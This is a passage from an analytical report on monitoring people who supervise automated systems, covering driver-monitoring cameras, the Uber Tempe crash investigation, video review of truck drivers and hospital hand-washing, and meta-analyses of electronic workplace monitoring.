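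The errors occurred because the software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze but not the distance to what the driver is looking at, so it can't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. The system would have to detect the phone itself, since measuring gaze direction more precisely would not solve the problem. Detecting the phone is difficult because the camera on the steering column can't film the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

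This small test used one person, three inches taller than the driver in the crash, and 15 classified looks in a stationary car. It shows that the system could miss a phone held there, but not how often it would or whether it did so in Philadelphia. Drinking and speeding would have been dangerous even if the system had worked perfectly.

### What Euro NCAP and the IIHS now test

Euro NCAP's rating is voluntary, but manufacturers advertise good results. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes the scheme in use since January, which makes "safe driving" one of four parts of the rating. According to Auto Express, drowsiness and distraction warnings used to be worth two points, while the new scheme offers 25 for driver monitoring. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) reached version 1.2 in July, so manufacturers should check the limits above against the newer text.

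Version 1.1 also requires a system to detect a phone in the driver's hand. According to the NTSB's summary, the phone positions tested include several on the steering wheel, up to the highest point that is still below the driver's view through the windscreen. If that is right, a car could pass those tests and still miss a phone held between the driver's eyes and the road, as the driver in Philadelphia probably held hers. The NTSB has asked the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require systems that can distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and has asked Ford to include this capability in its new cars.

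In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, has rated the safeguards of partly automated cars since 2024. For a good rating, IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* requires a system to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, and to give visual and audible warnings when the driver's attention is not on the road. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists further requirements, including that the driver take part in automatic lane changes and that the automation not work when the driver's seat belt is unfastened. The tests also include a driver holding a rectangular object in place of a phone, and attempts to trick the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

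IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports large differences in how quickly cars responded to an inattentive driver. One system responded after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. A hands-on Nissan system gave visual and audible warnings after about six seconds but took about 21 to add a third warning, a pulse of the brakes. Seven other systems had not combined two kinds of warning after 15 seconds.

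A system can rate well against its competitors and still have serious gaps. The NTSB notes that the IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* both rated BlueCruise higher than other manufacturers' systems, though the two organisations sometimes disagreed about the same car.

The European Union has required distraction warnings based on the driver's gaze in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The warnings must work whether the driver or the car is steering. The United States has no comparable standard, but NHTSA has been researching one and presented early results in November 2025.

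### Tesla's recall and the sleeping drivers

In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to better ensure that drivers using Autopilot pay attention. Complaints have continued. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary in September about misuse of Autopilot and Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system. He cited an NBC News count of 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Tesla says both systems require fully attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel.

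If the videos are genuine, some Teslas kept driving with a sleeping driver for at least as long as somebody filmed them. But 43 videos can't show how common this is, because nobody knows how many other drivers slept unfilmed or how many miles Tesla owners drove. More videos in 2026 could mean that more people were using the systems or watching for sleeping drivers. And a short clip usually doesn't show whether the car had given warnings or was about to slow down.

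Krishnamoorthi also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards for when something blocks the cabin camera or hides the driver's eyes. Any manufacturer that uses a camera faces this problem, since people can obstruct or defeat one, deliberately or by accident. When a system can't see the driver's eyes, it is safer to treat that as a fault that needs a response than to assume the driver is paying attention. But drivers whose glasses regularly interfere with the camera will then get false warnings.

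### When most warnings are wrong

Even an accurate system can give mostly false warnings, because drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose a system checks 10,000 one-minute windows of driving, and the driver is inattentive in 2% of them. The system detects 90% of the inattentive windows and wrongly flags 5% of the attentive ones.

| | Inattentive | Attentive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 180 | 490 | 670 |
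| No warning | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 warnings, or about 27%, are correct. In general, if p is the share of windows in which the driver is inattentive, h the system's hit rate and f its false alarm rate,

share of warnings that are correct = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f).

In this example, a perfect hit rate would raise the share of correct warnings only from 27% to 29%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise that share to 65%. When inattention is rare, a manufacturer that wants drivers to believe the warnings should work on reducing false alarms first.

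Ten thousand minutes is about 167 hours of driving, so this driver gets about four warnings an hour, of which three are false. People who get many useless warnings tend to ignore them, as the New York clinicians did with their reminders, or look for a way to switch them off. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) includes an evaluation on real roads, and Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the score for driver monitoring if drivers would have serious trouble accepting the system.

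How many false warnings are tolerable depends on what the system does when it issues one. A chime does little harm, so being right one time in four may be good enough. Stopping the car on a highway is dangerous and needs much better evidence, which is one reason to escalate in steps. If an inattentive driver stays inattentive and the system's errors in different windows are independent, the chance that the driver has been inattentive throughout rises from 27% after one flag to about 87% after two in a row. In practice the errors are probably not independent, because glasses or low sun that cause an error in one minute will often cause another in the next, so the real figure is likely to be lower.

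Comparing drivers by their warning counts can also mislead an employer, because the false alarm rate can differ between drivers. If a second driver is exactly as attentive as the first but wears glasses that raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%, the second driver gets 1,160 warnings in 10,000 minutes instead of 670. Collecting more data won't remove this difference, because it comes from the camera and not from chance. Before using such counts against anybody, the employer would have to check a sample of each driver's warnings.

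### What gaze cannot show

A driver can look at the road without thinking about it. The NTSB distinguishes deliberate misuse, such as texting, from unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering when there is too little to attend to. Gaze tracking is much better suited to catching deliberate misuse. Its timer starts only when the driver's eyes leave the road, so it never starts for a driver who daydreams while looking ahead. IIHS (2024) found that many systems' reminders were too late or too weak to rouse a driver whose mind had wandered.

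Gaze data doesn't show whether the driver has understood the situation either. A driver may see the car ahead looking bigger and bigger without realising that it is stationary, or may realise this and still do nothing. The NTSB cites research in which drivers detected a hazard but expected the automation to deal with it. Even a camera that tracked their eyes without error would have rated these drivers attentive until they crashed.

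Asking drivers to press a button now and then, or to answer a prompt like the "awareness checkpoints" that the EDPS suggests, might also help to detect a wandering mind. But pressing a button can become as automatic as touching the steering wheel, and a question may distract the driver at a bad moment. Inferring boredom from facial expressions would be even less reliable, and laws against inferring emotion may prohibit it in the workplace.

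The same limits apply to operators at a screen. Gaze tracking can show that a radiologist never looked at one corner of a scan, and so couldn't have assessed it, but not that the radiologist recognised a bleed in plain view. A camera monitoring a developer who approves an agent's commands would also need to be more precise than Ford's. At 60 centimetres from a screen, an error of 4.1 degrees is about 4 centimetres, or several lines of text. Specialised eye trackers are more precise, but an employer should probably try performance logs and planted errors first.

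### Whether monitoring prevents crashes

The evidence above covers where drivers look and how cars respond, not how many crashes the monitoring prevents. The two BlueCruise investigations show that a monitored driver can still crash, but investigators don't learn of the times a chime made a driver look up and brake in time. Ford sent NHTSA 35 reports of crashes involving its partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. These reports can't show whether the monitoring works either, because they don't include the number of miles driven and Ford didn't learn of every crash promptly.

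The IIHS says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, but that claim doesn't separate the camera's effect from the automation's. If automation makes drivers less attentive and monitoring restores some of that attention, a car with both could be no safer than an ordinary car, yet safer than the same car without monitoring. Measuring the camera's effect would require crash rates per mile for cars with the same automation but different monitoring. The European requirement could provide a before-and-after comparison, although other safety equipment has changed in the same years.

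There is more direct evidence that warnings don't fully solve the problem of attention. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* mentions two of the institute's studies in which drivers did not always pay attention despite monitoring and reminders. It also reports that drivers were more inclined to take an active role if the system stayed on while they steered a little within the lane. The NTSB likewise considers designing automation to keep drivers involved a stronger approach than relying on warnings. It notes, however, that shared steering helps only in systems that require hands on the wheel, so it would not have helped the two drivers using BlueCruise hands-free.

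## Recorded video and its review

Recorded video helps only after somebody watches it, notices a problem and acts on it, whereas a chime can make a driver look up within seconds. But video can reveal habits that no single warning shows, and it lets a reviewer ask why a lapse happened. Its value to an employer depends largely on which footage people watch.

### The unwatched camera in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. A camera filmed the operator throughout the trip, and investigators used the footage to work out where she had been looking. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the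 results.

The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes. The operator spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, including one look of 26.5 seconds. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. She last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

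The software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases, partly so that the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her during that second. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and avoid hitting her.

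Uber prohibited operators from using their phones, and its cameras could have shown who was breaking the rule. The company told investigators that managers checked footage infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers found 18 operators who broke the phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. These figures don't show how common phone use was, because Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

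Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to take, gave both jobs to one person and could run more cars. The NTSB points out that the second person could also have spotted hazards and reminded the first of her duties. Without that second person, the main way to discover phone use was to watch the recordings, which hardly anyone did.

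The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The operator comes first in these findings, but she shares the blame with others, whereas in Elish's moral crumple zone she would absorb all of it.

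Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video.

A chime during the operator's last look down would probably have come too late to prevent the crash. With a three-second limit, like Euro NCAP's, it would have sounded about three seconds before impact. According to the NTSB's braking figures, the car had to be braking fully by about two seconds before impact to stop in time, so she would have had about one second to look up, understand what was happening and brake. But she would have heard several earlier chimes, and a supervisor who got a report of the 26.5-second look would have had more than 20 minutes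 to stop the trip.

### How much footage people can watch

Suppose that a company films 100 operators who each work 2,000 hours a year. That produces 200,000 hours of video. Watching a random 1% at normal speed takes 2,000 hours, which is a full-time job for one person. If the year's footage contains 20 brief lapses, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

To raise the chance to 95%, the company would have to watch about 14% of the footage and employ 14 reviewers. Reviewers may also miss lapses, because watching hours of uneventful video for a rare event is much like watching Mackworth's clock. If a reviewer notices 80% of the lapses in the sample, the chance of finding any falls from 18% to 15%.

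Habits are much easier to find than rare lapses. The operator in Tempe looked down for a third of the trip, so a reviewer who checked ten random moments of it would have had about a 98% chance of catching her doing so at least once. One downward look may be innocent, but 50 random moments would probably have shown her looking down in somewhere between 20% and 50% of them. (The investigators analysed only this trip, so it isn't clear whether her earlier trips were similar.)

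Lack of staff doesn't seem a good excuse for Uber. Its Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Reviewing ten minutes of footage per operator each week would have taken about 42 hours, or less than three hours for each supervisor.

Random sampling can work well for frequent behaviour, as a project in twelve Californian nursing homes shows. In *COVID-19 prevention training with video-based feedback in nursing homes* (Ngai, Hsi and colleagues, 2025), reviewers watched randomly chosen one-hour blocks of video from corridors, entrances, nursing stations and break rooms. They noted whether staff cleaned their hands properly, wore masks and avoided touching their faces, and stopped after 25 observations. They generally needed only half an hour of footage, which took 15 minutes to watch at double speed. Each week the homes received a report card and a montage of good and bad examples to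 show to staff.

Over 22 months, the reviewers went through 8,881 blocks of 15 minutes each, or about 2,200 hours of video. That is not much more than the 1% sample in the example above, but it included more than 180,000 moments when a staff member came into view.

Errors in hand hygiene fell from 67.0% in the first month of measurement to 35.7% in the last. Staff touched their face or mask in 30.0% of observations at the start and 10.6% at the end. The project had no comparison group. Staff also received training in person, and the pandemic gave them a strong reason to learn, so the feedback may explain only part of the improvement.

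The footage also helped the team find causes of errors that had little to do with individual carelessness. Errors in hand hygiene were more common in entryways, where staff picked up their masks, so the team put hand sanitiser in front of the mask boxes. Errors were also more common at weekends, which an inspector who visited only on weekdays would have missed.

### Clips triggered by hard braking

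A company can use a device that saves a clip whenever something unusual happens, rather than sample video at random. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010) reports a test of this method by Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. Their participants were truck drivers who did all the driving themselves.

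Two carriers each fitted 50 trucks with a recorder that filmed the road and the driver. Carrier A drove long distances, and Carrier B made local and short-haul deliveries. When a truck braked, swerved or hit something hard enough, the recorder saved the eight seconds before that moment and the four seconds after it. Analysts at the recorder's vendor, DriveCam, scored the clips for severity (except those of collisions), and managers were supposed to review the more serious ones with the driver.

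During the first four weeks, the recorders ran, but drivers got no feedback and managers couldn't see the clips unless there was a crash. During the next 13 weeks, a light flashed whenever a recorder saved a clip, and managers could coach the drivers.

| Events per 10,000 miles | First 4 weeks | Next 13 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier A, all events | 1.9 | 1.2 | −38% |
| Carrier B, all events | 4.0 | 1.9 | −52% |
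| Carrier A, severe events | 0.22 | 0.09 | −59% |
| Carrier B, severe events | 0.36 | 0.20 | −44% |

The drop in events overall was statistically significant at both carriers, but the drop in severe events was not significant at either, since the recorders captured only 44 of them in total. The recorders also captured seven collisions, too few to show whether the programme prevented any.

The drivers knew about the recorders from the start, so the mere presence of a camera doesn't easily explain the improvement. But neither carrier had a comparison group, and the weather or traffic may have changed. The analysis also leaves out 23 of the 100 drivers, some of whom quit or withdrew.

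It is even less certain that watching the clips made the difference. At Carrier A, the 13 drivers who reviewed a clip with a manager reduced their events by 42%, while the other 23 reduced theirs by 34%. The researchers emphasise that only the first reduction was statistically significant, though it would narrowly have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. In absolute terms, both groups improved by about 0.7 events per 10,000 miles. Carrier B's managers rarely showed drivers the video and mostly sent reminders to everybody, yet its event rate fell further than Carrier A's.

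Some evidence does suggest that reviewing clips improves driving. The drivers who reviewed clips had about ten times as many severe events at the start as their colleagues, and their rate fell by three quarters while their colleagues' did not fall. However, neither change was statistically significant. Heavy Duty Trucking reports on a later Virginia Tech study of 354 drivers in seven fleets, in which driving improved in most cases but sporadic coaching was less effective. Employers who try coaching should therefore probably do it regularly.

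Hard braking is a poor trigger for filming the operators of automated vehicles. A truck driver who stops watching the road will sooner or later have to brake hard or swerve, but when automation steers and brakes, the ride can stay smooth even if nobody is watching. A hard-braking trigger would probably not have captured the 26.5-second look in Tempe. The trigger has to depend on what the operator does, as it did in Uber's later system. For a developer supervising an AI agent, the trigger could be approving a data-deleting command within a second of seeing it, and the clip could show the screen.

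### Continuous review of hand-washing

A hospital can also pay people to watch all the footage. Donna Armellino and colleagues tested this in a 17-bed intensive care unit at North Shore University Hospital. According to NEJM Clinician, the hospital placed cameras at every sink and hand-sanitiser dispenser and motion detectors in the doorways of patient rooms. Trained reviewers elsewhere watched the footage continuously and judged whether staff cleaned their hands before and after seeing each patient.

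In the first 16 weeks, staff got no feedback, and hand hygiene was acceptable in only 6% of the recorded events. The hospital then introduced a feedback system that included two large LED displays. *Video Auditing in Addition to Feedback Can Improve, Sustain Hand Hygiene Practices* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives the rate as 81.6% over the first 16 weeks of feedback and 87.9% over the following 75.

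The low rate in the first 16 weeks is good evidence that recording people is not enough, even if somebody reviews every minute. But the hospital also reinforced its training when it introduced feedback, so some of the jump may have come from staff learning what the reviewers counted. Relias Media's *Cameras + feedback = 88% HH compliance* reports that many staff had thought it was enough to clean their hands either before or after seeing a patient, or to wear gloves instead. To pass, they had to clean their hands both times, within ten seconds.

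Relias Media's *Candid camera boosts HCW hand hygiene rates* reports that hand hygiene also improved in neighbouring units. The hospital hoped that staff were carrying the habit with them, but something other than the cameras could also have caused the improvement. Cost had kept the hospital from extending the monitoring beyond intensive care. *Electronic monitoring of doffing using video surveillance to minimise error rate* notes that video surveillance of infection control has mostly been limited to research projects, and cost may be one reason.

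Infection Control Today's *Study finds remote video auditing dramatically increases hospital hand hygiene* reports more than 430,000 data points in 25 months, or roughly one every two and a half minutes. That volume can keep reviewers busy and let the hospital update its displays often. The operator of a reliable AI system may do nothing worth judging for hours, so continuous review would cost as much and the employer would learn far less from it.

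### Recorders in operating rooms

Reviewing a whole recording is more practical for an operation, which lasts a few hours and contains many decisions. *Evolution of the digital operating room*, a review of video technology in surgery, describes two ways of doing this. In a 2016 study, remote reviewers checked whether surgical teams were completing the safety checklist, and used a display board and text messages to tell them how far they had got. A group from several professions can also review the recording afterwards for problems such as poor organisation.

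The surgeon Teodor Grantcharov and his colleagues developed the "OR Black Box" for the second approach. It records video from inside the patient and from the room, along with sound and the patient's vital signs. In *First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study* (2020), Jung, Grantcharov and colleagues analysed 132 planned keyhole operations at one hospital. They counted a median of 20 errors and 8 unwanted events, such as bleeding, per operation. When errors are that frequent, a surgical team can learn a lot about its work from a few recordings. But the study only describes the operations, and does not show that reviewing recordings makes later operations safer.

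Surgical video also has the advantage of showing the work itself. The Tempe video showed the operator's face, so a reviewer had to infer what she was attending to. A radiologist or developer who supervises AI does most of the work in their head, so even a screen recording shows much less of it than surgical video shows of an operation.

### Letting software choose the clips

Software can reduce the amount of video that people have to watch. Suppose a program checks each minute of the 200,000 hours in the earlier example, flagging 90% of the lapses and wrongly flagging one ordinary minute in a thousand. It would select 18 of the 20 lapses and about 12,000 harmless clips from the 12 million minutes. A person spending 30 seconds on each clip could review them all in about 100 hours, a twentieth of the time needed for the random sample, which would probably have contained no lapses.

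But only one clip in about 670 would show a real lapse. Like a baggage screener, the reviewer might start dismissing clips by habit. The company could test for this by planting clips of known lapses. The false alarm rate in the example is also optimistic. At 5%, the rate used earlier for a driver monitoring system, the program would select 600,000 clips, which would take 5,000 hours to review. The company would do better to raise the threshold and accept that the program will miss more lapses.

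A program also finds only what it was designed to detect. If it detects closed eyes and phones, it will miss an operator who is reading a book. Reviewing a small random sample of the clips it did not flag would help the employer find such gaps.

Software can also review the video in place of a person and give feedback immediately, as a live alert does. Lacey, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of automatic video auditing with real-time feedback*, tested this on hand-washing in a hospital. Staff washed their hands more often and more thoroughly with the feedback, but their performance returned to its original level in the study's last phase. The researchers suggest that staff may have relied on the technology to keep track of their washing. If so, Bainbridge's point about unused skills applies to monitoring too, and an employer should check what happens when the feedback stops.

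### What the camera leaves out

The operator in Tempe told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. The cabin video showed her putting a phone into the console before the trip, but it could not settle the matter because the console was out of view. Investigators had to use the tablet's log, which showed that she had not touched the tablet for the last 19 minutes, and a streaming service's records, which showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

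The video of the road was misleading in a different way, because the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact and the crash looks almost unavoidable. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that a person could see much further than the video suggested. In a police test there, an officer driving slowly could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away. The officer knew where to look, so the test does not establish when an unsuspecting driver would have noticed the woman, but it does show that a reviewer with only the video could have wrongly cleared the operator.

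Other projects had similar gaps. The truck managers complained that pictures were poor at night and wanted clips longer than 12 seconds. In two of the nursing homes, no camera had a view of a sink, so Ngai and colleagues could not assess hand-washing with soap there. Before buying cameras, an employer should work out which behaviour it needs to see and check that a test recording shows it, with the test made at night if people work then.

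### Judging footage after the outcome is known

People who review a crash video know how it ends, so they tend to think the crash was easier to predict than it was (hindsight bias). They also tend to judge the operator's conduct more harshly than if the same conduct had ended well (outcome bias).

An experiment with doctors shows how much a case's outcome can affect reviewers' judgments. For *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which something had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent, and showed each reviewer one of the two. The share who rated the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

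The anaesthetists read written summaries, and watching video instead might reduce the bias or make it worse. They also knew that the patient had been harmed in every case, so the experiment doesn't compare cases with harm to cases without it.

About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Nobody was crossing, and no harm resulted. Her last look down before the crash was about one-fifth as long. The earlier lapse of attention was worse, but a manager who reviews footage only after crashes would never see a lapse like it unless a crash followed.

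The NTSB usefully guarded against hindsight by asking what an attentive driver could have noticed and when. The software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was still coming out of a curve then, and even an attentive driver might not have been looking in her direction. The NTSB therefore did not assume that the operator had the full 5.6 seconds to respond.

Employers can also hide the outcome from the reviewer. A truck clip could stop at the moment of hard braking, leaving out the four seconds that follow. The employer could mix these clips with uneventful ones from the same road and time of day, and ask the reviewer to rate the driver's attention in each. If drivers look at their phones just as often in the uneventful clips, the company has a problem with phone use that punishing the one driver who crashed won't solve.

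## How being watched changes people's work

People who know that their employer logs their decisions or films their faces may work differently. The employer hopes they will supervise the AI system better and keep doing so, but they may also become more stressed, learn to look busy, or return to their old habits once the camera is gone. Since the 1980s, researchers have published studies on the effects of "electronic performance monitoring", the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how people do their jobs. Most of the people they studied did the work themselves, often in call centres, rather than supervising a machine.

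### Average effects on performance and stress

Two meta-analyses published in 2022 combined the results of many studies of electronic monitoring at work. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but it was associated with more stress. Siegel, König and Lazar, in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples and reached similar conclusions. The two teams searched much the same literature, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had used separate data.

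Siegel and colleagues report how strongly monitoring correlates with four outcomes.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. If an employer monitors half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen monitored employee is more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For performance, even the top of the confidence interval means that the monitored employee performs better only about 52% of the time.

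Monitoring's relationship to performance can differ between workplaces even when the average correlation is near zero. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies across studies with a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the correlations are roughly normally distributed, most lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and nearly half are above zero. An employer who starts monitoring might therefore see a modest gain or a modest loss in performance, and the average does little to predict which.

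It is less certain that monitoring causes the stress. The correlation between them was 0.16 in field studies but 0.00 in laboratories. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect. This is plausible, since some are very short and have no consequences for anybody's job. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But almost all the field studies compared workplaces with and without monitoring, or asked employees about both their monitoring and their stress. Their results may partly reflect the jobs themselves, since repetitive jobs with little freedom are easier to monitor and may be stressful even without it.

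Monitored employees engaged in slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing online, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues, even though monitoring is partly meant to stop it. They may see monitoring as a sign of distrust and want to get even. Alternatively, employers may monitor more where staff already break the rules, which could produce the same correlation even if monitoring reduced rule-breaking. All but one of the studies took place in the field, and they relied on what employees reported about themselves or their colleagues.

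According to GlobalSpec's *Does tracking your employees actually make them more productive?*, Elisa Giacosa of the University of Turin and colleagues reviewed 57 empirical studies in 2023 and found mixed results. In some studies, people who knew they were being observed felt more motivated and valued the objective measurement, while in others they performed poorly, perhaps in retaliation.

### Transparency, control, targets and feedback

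Ravid and colleagues found that employees have better attitudes when the employer monitors openly and less invasively. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of this research with 73 samples, gives more detailed figures. Transparency correlated at 0.24 with attitudes such as satisfaction and a sense of fairness, as did giving employees some control over how and when they were monitored. More invasive monitoring correlated at −0.17 with attitudes and −0.22 with performance, although the performance figure comes from only six samples and its confidence interval almost reaches zero.

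This is good evidence that employees prefer open monitoring, but not that they work better under it. Only two samples tested how transparency affects task performance, and only two tested how it affects stress. The researchers considered two samples too few to analyse.

The early version also suggested that the stated purpose of monitoring matters. Task performance was somewhat better when employers monitored for safety or administrative reasons (a correlation of 0.20) and slightly worse when they gave no reason (−0.05, which could be chance). Siegel and colleagues, however, found no clear difference in performance between purposes. Across all purposes, the early version found a small positive correlation with task performance (0.11), but the final version of 2022 does not conclude that monitoring improves performance. Employers have other reasons to explain their monitoring, but they shouldn't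 count on the explanation to raise hit rates.

Monitoring was more strongly correlated with lower job satisfaction when it came with performance targets (−0.25) than when it didn't (−0.08), and there was no sign that the targets improved performance. But targets can work when they measure the result the employer wants. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel use, especially when they had a specific limit to meet.

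The results for feedback are harder to explain. When the monitoring system gave employees feedback, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction. Without feedback, the correlations were −0.02 and −0.10. Performance was slightly better with feedback, but the difference could be due to chance. An older meta-analysis by Carroll (2006) covered only monitoring used to give feedback and found a positive correlation with performance. Feedback also helped in the vigilance experiments that Klein and Feltmate reviewed.

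One possible explanation is that the value of feedback depends on what people would know without it. A call-centre agent can usually tell that a call went badly, so a daily score adds pressure but little information. An operator who approves a faulty command may never find out otherwise, so the feedback may be worth the added stress. Another possible explanation is that the workplaces that gave feedback were more stressful for other reasons, since the meta-analysis compares different studies with each other.

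### Hand-washing when the badges came off

Studies that follow the same workplace for years can show whether a change lasts. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied hospital staff whose badges recorded each use of a hand-sanitiser dispenser. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that the study covered more than 5,200 caregivers in 71 units at 42 hospitals, some for as long as three and a half years.

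Staff used the dispensers an average of 28.4 times a day per bed in the 17 days before tracking began and 46 times at its launch, an increase of about 60%. Workers without badges did not change their habits, so a general hygiene campaign is an unlikely explanation. Use kept rising for 20 months and then declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of tracking, still well above the level before tracking. The researchers calculated that at this rate of decline the whole gain would take ten years to disappear.

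In nine units, the hospitals stopped tracking individuals but kept counting how often staff used the dispensers. Use fell to below its pre-programme level. (UCLA Anderson Review gives 28.4 uses a day for these units afterwards, compared with 35 before the study. It also gives 28.4 for the period before tracking began, so the figure may be a mistake in one of the two places.) Staats and colleagues suggest that external pressure had crowded out the caregivers' own motivation. If so, a temporary monitoring programme can leave an employer worse off than no programme.

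The nine units are a small, non-random sample. A hospital might stop tracking because its managers have lost interest in hand hygiene, and that loss of interest might itself lead staff to wash less. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people form a habit if they do something under observation for long enough.

Staats and colleagues also found that units with stronger hand-washing norms gained more from the badges. An employer who introduces monitoring because nobody takes the work seriously may therefore benefit least from it.

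### Phone assemblers behind a screen

Hand-washing is a short, fixed procedure, and hospital managers know exactly how they want it done. When workers can find better ways to do a job, watching them may hinder them. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a factory in southern China that employed 14,000 people and could make two million mobile devices a week. Managers had a clear view across floors as long as several football fields, hat colours showed each worker's role, and whiteboards at the end of each line displayed output and quality.

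Bernstein began by placing three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers. They lived in the factory dormitories, and only three managers knew who they were. They recorded what they had seen during breaks, which produced about 800 hours of observation in eleven working days. The secrecy mattered because workers who know about a study may change their behaviour for the researcher (the Hawthorne effect). The students found that workers hid some of what they did from anyone watching, using codes and other methods that took effort.

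Bernstein then ran a five-month field experiment in which some teams worked behind a screen. Those teams produced more, and the improvement lasted. He argues that privacy let workers try out small improvements, depart from the official procedure when that helped, and concentrate without distraction. Earlier factory studies he cites describe similar concealment. In one, superiors told managers to carry out surprise inspections, but the managers phoned ahead with the time and route.

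Bernstein's experiment gave privacy to groups, not individuals, so each worker still had colleagues nearby. The factory also kept measuring output, which is how we know the screened teams produced more. The experiment is therefore evidence against watching how people work, but not against measuring what they achieve. It also comes from one factory, where workers had useful improvements to hide, and privacy would help less where workers used it to sleep.

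### Why the results conflict

Being watched can affect people in several ways at once. The table lists five of them and what to expect from each after monitoring stops.

| Mechanism | While monitoring lasts | After it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | People learn what they missed and correct it | Part of the gain should remain |
| Deterrence | People avoid what could get them into trouble | The gain should disappear |
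| Audience effect | Practised tasks go better and difficult ones worse | Both changes should disappear |
| Loss of autonomy | People experiment less, or resent the distrust | Resentment may remain |
| Shifted effort | People do more of what the employer counts and less of the rest | Effort should shift back |

Many employers expect monitoring to work by deterrence. In the economic version of this argument, employees can do less than they should because their employer can't fully see how hard they work, and monitoring makes this harder to hide. It should therefore improve performance only where people could do better if they tried. Caregivers who skip hand-washing could do better, and the sharp rise in hand-washing when the badges arrived fits deterrence well. Deterrence alone doesn't explain the later fall below the starting level, which may also reflect lost motivation.

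Because of the audience effect, the same monitoring can improve one person's work and worsen another's. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Social Context*, Aiello and Kolb (1995) had people enter data with or without monitoring. Highly skilled participants keyed more entries when monitored, while less skilled ones keyed fewer. Participants felt least stressed if they were not monitored or worked in a close-knit group.

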